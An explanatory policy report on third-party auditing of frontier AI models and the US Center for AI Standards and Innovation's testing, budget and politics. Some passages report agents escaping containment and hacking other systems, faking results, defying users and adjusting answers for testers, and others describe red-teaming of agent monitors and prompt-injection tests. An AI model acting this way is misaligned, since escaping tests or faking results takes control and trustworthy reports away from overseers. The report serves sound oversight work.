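# Government-run networks of vetted third-party auditors for frontier AI models, and the role of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

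## What auditing a frontier AI model means and what a government network would add

In a proposed government network of third-party auditors for frontier AI, private organisations would check the most capable AI models and the companies that build them, while a public authority would decide who may do the checking and on what terms. Many countries handle company accounts in a similar way, with private firms doing the audits and a public body that sets the rules and can punish bad auditors. As of early December 2026, the United States appears to have no federal licensing scheme for AI auditors in force. A small group of evaluators works with AI companies under voluntary contracts, some companies have promised to use more of them, and several bills are before Congress.

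"Frontier" has no single definition. Bills often define it by the amount of computation used to train a model, for example more than 10^26 operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance on broad tests of ability is no more than a year behind the best.

### Evaluation, audit, accreditation and licence

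Halden, a hypothetical company, plans to release a model called Halden-4. It has published a safety framework, which is its own set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. In it, Halden promises that if a model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, the company will not release it until safeguards block that use.

An evaluation is a test of what Halden-4 can do or tends to do. Someone gives the model 40 hacking tasks and it completes 22. That is a measurement, and it leaves open whether 22 is acceptable. It may not even be a good measurement, since, as CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out, building evaluations that reliably measure the intended thing is notoriously hard. (CDT is the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit.)

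An audit is an outsider's check of Halden against a stated standard, here Halden's own framework. The auditor may rerun the hacking tasks, but will also want to know whether the safeguards work, whether Halden tested the version it is about to ship, and who approved the release on what evidence. The standard must exist before the audit starts so that the auditor knows what information to collect, according to a note in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work. CDT (2025) observes that a finding against a stated standard can trigger a required fix or keep a product off the market.

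Accreditation applies to the auditor, not the model. Suppose Halden wants to use a firm called Northgate. A recognised body examines Northgate and formally finds it competent and impartial for a stated kind of work, perhaps cybersecurity but not biology. A licence is legal permission to do audits that count under a law, and the state can suspend or revoke it. If a statute required Halden to have an audit before release, only a licensed auditor's report would satisfy it. An unlicensed university group might write a better report, and one worth reading, but it would have no legal effect. A law can make accreditation a condition of the licence, which is probably why people confuse the two.

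The distinction between evaluations and audits is less clear in practice. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the most capable AI agents, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR could not find the upper limit of its abilities with those tasks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is much closer to an audit. Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risk from its models was low. METR, which saw a private version of the report and other non-public data, agreed about the risk but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A test score alone could not establish this, because it concerns how Anthropic applied its own rule.

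METR has been wary of the word "audit". In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had never intended to claim to have audited anything. But Brundage and colleagues count one of its later reviews of an Anthropic risk report among the first frontier AI audits, and place it at the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels.

### Why it matters who picks the checker

When Halden tests its own model, that is a first-party check. When a bank tests Halden-4 before buying it, that is a second-party check, because the bank has a user's interest in the result. ISO/IEC put regulators in this category too, reasoning that they act for the people who will use the product. A third-party check comes from someone independent of the provider who has no user's interest in the result.

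Under the notes to these definitions, an outside body's work still counts as a first-party check if the body acts on the provider's behalf and under its control. Being paid by the provider does not amount to being under its control. But control comes in degrees, and a company that chooses its own checker has quite a lot of it. Halden can look for a lenient firm before it signs anything, narrow the questions, and decline to renew after a harsh report. Northgate knows this while writing the report, and that knowledge can soften some of the wording even if nobody is corrupt.

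Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Because there are only a few frontier AI developers, an auditor that specialises in them will depend on a few large clients from the start.

Refusing AI companies' money solves only part of the problem. METR is funded mainly by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and declines donations from employees of frontier companies. But it still relies on those companies for free use of their models, and it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer allows it. The consulting firm Accenture will depend on the developer for money as well. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, though it said when announcing the arrangement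 that pooled or government funding would be better.

### Who does the outside testing now

METR is strongest at testing what AI agents can do on a computer without help, from small code edits to whole research projects. It has also begun testing AI companies' defences. METR's *Updates* list two three-week exercises from 2026 in which outsiders looked for and found weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

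Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive the people who use or examine them. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies how models behave, including towards testers. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that in August 2026 Transluce found that frontier models adapt to whoever they believe is asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. This is a concern for anyone who relies on test results alone.

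The main government institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, the US national standards body. Since autumn 2026, CAISI's official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Both institutes have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. In some projects, they have also had deeper access than most private evaluators get, such as access to a model's written reasoning.

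Contractors bring staff and knowledge of how customers use AI. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many existing evaluations measure only performance and miss problems such as how often a model writes insecure code. Accenture's work for Anthropic will include attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest $1 billion or more over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

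Accredited security assessors are firms that already check cloud services and networks against government security rules. They are well suited to judge whether a thief could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They have much less practice at judging what a model will do once it is running.

Existing outside scrutiny is more limited than it seems. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and comparatively few assessments looked at how companies govern risk. A few evaluators have since gained deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access.

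### Why demand rose in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped containment during a security test and triggered a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code for AI models. Within days, six House members from both parties proposed mandatory security audits by auditors whom the Commerce Department would accredit, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who wrote that no government agency had both the mandate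 and the expertise to investigate, and that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

### The five jobs of a network

A government network would take five jobs away from the company under audit, or create them where nobody does them at all.

| Job | What the public authority does | What happens when a company simply hires an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
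| Admitting auditors | Examines competence and conflicts of interest before an auditor may work | The company judges for itself who is good enough |
| Assigning them | Picks the auditor for each developer, or limits the developer's choice | The company picks |
| Securing their access | Backs the auditor with a legal right to see models, records and staff | The contract sets the access, and the company can refuse to sign |
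| Checking their work | Reviews reports and repeats some of the tests | Readers have to trust the report, sometimes with parts missing |
| Removing them | Suspends or revokes the licence of a careless auditor | The company can drop a strict auditor, and nobody can strike off a lax one |

The evidence is strongest on access. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms of the outside review of the Hugging Face incident and supplied data on a single week of it. This deserves some caution because it is a critic relaying press coverage. METR's first-hand account of a different engagement is stronger evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public information and left it free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but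 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

That may well be a fair reason, but readers learn METR's verdict without being able to retrace it, and no supervisor has a right to read the full text on their behalf. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, executives and in some cases regulators should receive unredacted reports. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. No such body exists for AI today, so no one checks the auditors or can remove them.

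A process for admitting auditors is missing in a more basic way, because there are few standards to judge applicants against. Krywko found no standard for what a rigorous AI audit entails, and Anthropic concedes that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists quality, skills and access to information among the problems in the wider market for AI checks.

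Hired or invited evaluation can still be useful. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important issue, under a contract Anthropic had agreed to. A network can also do all five jobs and still achieve little if the standard is poor. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

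### The alternatives

The government could do the testing itself. Reuters reported that Senator Mark Warner wanted developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the National Security Agency before release, and at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing Senator Maria Cantwell discussed the need for a strong federal testing apparatus. A government tester doesn't depend on keeping clients, and it can use secret intelligence that no private firm should hold. Brundage and colleagues object that most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists and to match the industry's pace, and that relying on governments concentrates too much power over AI oversight. The objection is serious, though the paper's many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates for the work. It is also weaker for narrow subjects like weapons, where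 the government's own experts may know more than anyone outside. Arnold and Llerena propose a federal accident investigator, modeled on the body that investigates plane crashes, with power to compel documents and testimony and freedom to bring in groups like METR. It could operate alongside a network, since it would start work only after something had gone wrong.

Industry self-policing needs no new law and leaves the work with the people who know the systems best. Curi reported in September 2026 that the White House preferred it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September, includes a pledge to partner with outside auditors or evaluators, but it is voluntary. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that three state legislators requested an industry-wide safety pact, which would also be voluntary. The Frontier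 Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, describes some third-party assessments as a way to bring in specialists or add capacity during busy periods of testing. That is useful, but it treats outsiders as extra help rather than as a check on the developers. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told Curi that such efforts depend on the companies' goodwill, which he did not think sufficient. Audits also cost money, so if only the careful companies pay for them, the careless ones gain a competitive edge.

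OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed each other's systems, and Elon Musk suggested in September that American and Chinese laboratories could examine each other's models. A rival laboratory has the computing power and skill to do this, and knows where developers take shortcuts. But it also has reasons to exaggerate the faults it finds, or to go easy in the hope of the same treatment. Peer review may be tolerable for a finished model, since a rival can test it without learning how its maker trained it. An audit of the maker's records could reveal that information, and OpenAI seems unlikely to open its training logs to Anthropic, let alone to a laboratory in China.

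## What the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does now

CAISI is the closest thing the United States has to a public authority for frontier AI auditing, but it does not yet license, assign or supervise outside auditors. It mostly tests models itself, under agreements that companies are free to refuse. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out CAISI's current mandate, which provides for voluntary agreements with private evaluators as well as developers. A network of auditors would therefore build on authority CAISI already has.

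### Three names since 2023

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023, by administrative decision rather than by statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. The institute continued after the order was rescinded. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki entry, puts its first budget at $10 million and dates its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to August 2024. The institute and its British counterpart also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the first joint evaluation by the two governments.

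Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the name CAISI on 3 June 2025, according to *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. NIST (2025) said Lutnick was acting under Trump's direction and that the body would stay within NIST.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISI's third name, the one with "Super Intelligence" in it, appears to follow from that order and was in use by 28 October. The order left existing legal definitions alone, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

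The executive branch chose all three names. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute sets out CAISI's duties. A later secretary could therefore probably rewrite them as easily as Lutnick did.

CAISI's job changed along with its name in 2025. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and technology policy, reported that Commerce had adjusted the priorities to make CAISI industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. Under its current mandate, CAISI concentrates on risks it can demonstrate, such as those from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and other problems, and helps industry write voluntary standards. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* lists six technical teams as of April 2026 and counts 17 tasks that the administration's AI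 Action Plan gave them.

CAISI is also supposed to represent the United States abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It therefore has to measure the dangers of American models and also argue against some of the rules that other countries might write in response to those dangers. A testing laboratory may be able to manage this conflict, but it would be more serious for an authority that supervised auditors, because a foreign regulator could use a harsh audit of an American company as evidence.

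### How CAISI tests models before release

Developers that sign agreements with CAISI let it evaluate models before public release, assess them after release, and carry out other research. CAISI announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, presumably the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. The announcement does not list which terms changed.

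Suppose Halden, the hypothetical company with a new model called Halden-4, has signed such an agreement. Before release, it gives CAISI access to a version of Halden-4 with some or all of its safeguards off, which NIST says developers frequently do. If the ordinary Halden-4 refuses to write attack code, a tester can't tell whether the model is unable to write it or has only been trained to refuse. Testing with the safeguards off comes closer to measuring what the model can do. Measuring how hard the safeguards are to defeat takes a separate test on the version the public will use.

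Specialists from other agencies can take part in the testing, and experts from across government regularly give feedback on it through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Since CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, other agencies may well lead the classified ones. A government weapons expert can compare a model's answers with knowledge that no university publishes, which few private auditors could do.

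Halden then decides what to do about the findings. NIST describes the results as "voluntary product improvements", and the company can ship Halden-4 unchanged.

The public learns little about this. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website that described the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer.

### A published evaluation of a Chinese model

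*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is an example of CAISI's current work. It covers a model that the Beijing-based company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI needed no agreement with Z.ai because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran the model on its own cloud servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the set-up worked.

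For comparison, CAISI used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the tests of ability, it ran these models without their system-level safeguards, the filters around a model that block certain requests. Any refusals the developers had trained into the models stayed in place. Ordinary customers get the models with the filters on, so this comparison probably depended on the companies' cooperation.

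| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewrite command-line tools in another programming language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real software projects | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
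| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

All scores are percentages, but of different things. ExploitBench, for instance, gives a model 41 flaws and awards up to 16 markers of progress on each, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. The score is the share of available markers that the model earns.

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by about 36 on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own uncontaminated test, meaning one whose questions and answers have not leaked into a model's training data. Contamination may explain part of the difference between the two software tests, though the tasks also differ and PortBench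 looks harder for every model. Whatever the cause, a tester who relied on public benchmarks would have rated GLM-5.2 much higher.

To combine many tests into one measure of ability, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

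When a model's ability θᵢ equals a task's difficulty δⱼ, its chance of success p is one half. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), so they grow tenfold each time ability rises by about 2.3, which CAISI's charts show as 400 points. Adding 400 points would raise a model's chance of success at a task from 50% to about 91%. CAISI fitted the overall scale to 15 benchmarks and 35 models, and made a separate scale for hacking. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, and matched Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking, which was about four months old.

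The method assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model. A model that was excellent at chemistry and poor at programming would get a middling overall number, which would be a bad guide to its risk in chemistry. The separate hacking scale partly addresses this problem. CAISI said it chose the formula because it is simple and predicts results well.

CAISI also tested whether malicious instructions planted in emails, calendar entries and documents in a simulated office could hijack GLM-5.2. None of 31 publicly known attacks ever worked. The model resisted attacks that an automated system had tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American models.

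The results on misuse were less reassuring. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks, it never refused to build the attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. The tests measured only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its refusals.

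This is good evaluation work, and the appendix would let another tester repeat much of it. But small choices can change the scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and computing budgets. Two honest auditors could easily disagree by that much. The evaluation also isn't an audit, because CAISI did not look at how Z.ai made decisions or whether the company had kept to any safety framework.

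### Uneven publication

CAISI completed the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A shorter joint study, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), followed six days later and covered a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models, which the study did not name, averaged 76.2%, as Shen reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

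These dates are hard to reconcile with Transformer's report that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Perhaps the stop covered only some models, or the administration relaxed it for Chinese ones. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, fits the record better. It reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that in August members of Congress had begun asking why.

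CAISI has since resumed some publication. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduced a draft guide that CAISI released for public comment on 24 November. Uplift is the help a model gives someone beyond what that person already knows. An earlier draft, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, dealt with tests that run without human graders. According to that draft, consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". NIST has also listed a new CAISI document on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. This guidance matters for a network because an authority can't easily judge auditors' work without some agreed idea of good practice. But it is voluntary, and the uplift guide is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

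CAISI's three model assessments on NIST's 2026 lists are all of Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3), and they include American models mainly for comparison. There may be good reasons to keep tests of unreleased American models private, including trade secrets and the risk of helping attackers. But the public still can't read the government's detailed assessments of the models most Americans use.

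### Scale, DualChem and other outside partners

CAISI already relies on outsiders to build some of its tests. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds testing systems for governments and businesses. The partnership is a cooperative research and development agreement, which allows a federal laboratory and a private partner to do research together. Its first benchmark, DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

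DualChem is a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that experts selected and PhD-level reviewers checked. Its questions are ambiguous because the same procedure might make a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on plainly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%.

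More worryingly, the models' assessments of how serious a question was often differed from experts', and the models usually answered even when they identified possible harmful uses. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern. This suggests that a developer can't assume a model will refuse to answer just because it identifies a danger.

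The division of labour is useful to anyone designing a network. The government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, and Scale provided the staff and skill to write the test. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He also said Scale could repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about. Scale has a commercial interest in that claim, but it is plausible, and the arrangement offers a small agency a way to get more tests than it could write itself.

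Scale's role falls well short of an auditor's. It helped design a test, but the agreement gives it no right to inspect a developer's records or rule on a release. If it wanted to become an auditor, its business with private companies would raise questions about conflicts of interest. NIST also lists a similar research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit, and an arrangement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluation when the government procures AI. Both let CAISI draw on other organisations' work, but neither gives it a way to declare which outsiders are competent to audit a frontier developer.

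### NIST's separate evaluation platform

Another part of NIST has begun a testing programme that is easily confused with CAISI's. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July that the AI Technology Evaluation would use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs what appears to be the same programme and describes a "sequestered testbed" for researchers.

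"Sequestered" means that the organisers keep the test data from the people whose systems they are grading, which guards against contamination. CAISI keeps some of its tests private for the same reason. But while the platform gives researchers a common measure of performance, CAISI looks for abilities that threaten national security. It sometimes tests unreleased models with their safeguards off, so it depends on confidential agreements with a few companies. A good score on the platform might help a buyer choose a model, but would not establish that the model is safe to release.

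### No power to demand a model or stop a release

CAISI cannot block a release or compel a company to hand over a model. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, expanded voluntary review but did not require licensing or advance clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers can withdraw at any time, as Sexton (2026) pointed out in *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting on behalf of the think tank Third Way.

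The federal government can still stop a model by other means. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, which in effect suspended access to the model worldwide. According to Sexton, another company had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) and told officials who weren't involved in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed.

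CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed Chris Fall, CAISI's director at the time, on what the model could do. Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which came from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Fall later held technical meetings with Anthropic, but the pressure on Commerce to work towards restoring access came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles.

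The government can stop a release, and CAISI can study the danger, but nothing formally connects the two. Better tests would not fix this. Under the present arrangement, even if a network's auditors reported to CAISI, and CAISI repeated their tests and agreed with all their findings, the decision might still depend on who called the White House.

### Short-lived directors and a small budget

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer linked this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. Fall replaced him and resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director, according to ABC News, which reported other departures too. CAISI has had respected specialists, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But its agreements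 with developers depend on trust, which is hard to build when the director keeps changing.

Published figures for CAISI's annual budget differ because some include a temporary loan. The Associated Press reports $10 million, which matches the regular appropriation from Congress. Sexton reports $15 million. Transformer explains that this total adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which CAISI is spreading over two years. The $10 million figure is the better guide to what CAISI can rely on, because the loan runs out and cannot fund permanent staff.

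The comparison with Britain also depends on which budget figure is used for CAISI. The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million for the UK institute. Transformer wrote that the UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, which implies a little under $90 million if CAISI has $15 million, so the two accounts roughly agree on the UK budget. Transformer also reported that the UK institute has more than three times CAISI's staff.

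The appropriation is roughly what the original institute started with, although CAISI now has agreements with more developers and a longer list of duties. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, has urged policymakers to give it more money and support. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the budget to $20 million and write CAISI's role into law. Sexton favours $100 million, the same amount as in a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a broader House proposal.

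More money would probably help, but the British case suggests that it isn't the only factor. Like CAISI, the UK institute has no direct regulatory powers, yet Transformer found that it seemed to have more influence across its government. The developers' own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the UK institute found and none from CAISI. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that CAISI found nothing, since it might have reported problems privately or in classified form.

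### Informal reporting to the White House

According to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The story cited two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. In its statement, it instead discussed Trump's new AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, and a report on risks that he had commissioned.

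Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should make such decisions. Others think that being closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence, and perhaps more money.

The second view has some merit. During the Fable dispute, people with access to the president had far more influence than the people who had tested the model, so a tester with direct access to the White House might at least be heard. Britain offers a partial precedent. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer treats such links as a source of the institute's influence.

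But Leung's second job is public, while CAISI's reported arrangement is informal. CAISI was never very independent, since it answers to a politically appointed secretary and has no statute to protect it, but an informal arrangement would make it harder for outsiders to learn whether anyone had asked it to drop a test or change a conclusion. CAISI also publishes so little about American models that readers would have few results to help them judge whether something had been withheld. The concern is stronger because the administration had already removed a director after four days and, by Transformer's account, halted publication.

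## Deciding what obliges companies to accept an audit

CAISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and neither can private auditors. Anyone designing a network therefore has to decide early whether companies will be bound to accept audits by their own promise, a contract or a legal duty. Much of the later design depends on this choice, since a licence to audit is worth little if no company has to hire a licensed auditor.

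### Promise, contract and legal duty

Suppose Halden announces that an outsider will check its safeguards every year. The announcement binds only Halden, and Halden decides who does the check and when it begins. If Halden drops the idea, it will usually face nothing worse than bad press and awkward questions from customers. A promise that Halden never meant to keep might count as deceiving customers or investors, so its lawyers have a reason to word such promises loosely.

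A contract is firmer because it binds both sides. If Halden hires Northgate, their contract can specify what triggers the audit, such as a date or the completion of a new model. Halden still picks the auditor. If it shuts Northgate out halfway through, Northgate can sue for its fee, but members of the public who wanted to read the report can't sue. CAISI's testing agreements are less binding than such a contract because developers can withdraw at any time.

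Contracts put more pressure on a developer to accept an audit when the other party has something the developer needs. A government department could refuse to buy Halden-4 without an audit, or an insurer could refuse to cover it. Halden would then lose business by declining the audit, although a company with enough other customers could accept that loss.

A legal duty to accept audits applies to every company that fits the statute's definition, including those that would never have volunteered. The statute sets when an audit is required, perhaps once a year or before each release, and lets either the company or the state choose the auditor. Refusal can lead to a fine, a court order or, in the strictest version, a ban on releasing the model. The drawback is that legislators have to define in advance which companies and risks count, and a rigid definition can be out of date within a year or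 two in this field.

The US federal government has so far relied on promises and voluntary agreements. The clearest legal duty to accept an audit comes from a state, Illinois.

### The Accord's four commitments

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the Accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. It is a short document, two pages including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Much of its wording appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Each company commits to four "layers":

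1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
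4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The line about hacking follows several incidents at the companies that signed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

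This arrangement is sensible and resembles how large companies already have their accounts checked. At Halden, engineers might run a monitor that raises an alarm if Halden-4 tries to leave its test environment. A second team would simulate an escape to see whether the alarm goes off, and Northgate would then run its own check. The board committee would read both reports.

But Northgate's question under the third layer is narrow, because "as intended" presumably means as Halden intended. If Halden designed its monitor to read one session in a thousand, and it does, Northgate could truthfully report that the control works. The third layer doesn't clearly require anyone outside Halden to judge whether one in a thousand is enough.

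### The December deadlines

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met members of the administration's Super Intelligence Force and the White House published some. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, which is a weaker commitment than the others. The December list of companies includes SpaceX in place of xAI.

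Oddly, companies can hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, although an auditor needs a standard to audit against. The auditor could spend January learning how the company works, or helping to write the standards, in which case it would be checking its own work in February.

The description of the auditor's job has also changed. Under the Accord, an outside party assesses whether controls work. According to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model sounds like a continuing technical task, while assessing controls sounds more like a periodic review of the company. The difference may just be loose drafting, but a company could cite whichever text required less of it.

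None of the officials Stan names as attending the meeting works at CAISI. The group included Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, and three vice-chairs of the task force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. The administration therefore seems to have taken its most concrete step towards outside auditing without a visible role for CAISI, its own testing body.

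### What the Accord leaves open

Only six companies promised in the Accord to hire an auditor, and each picks its own. Amazon and Microsoft made no such promise, though Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it has no penalty for failing to hire an auditor, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

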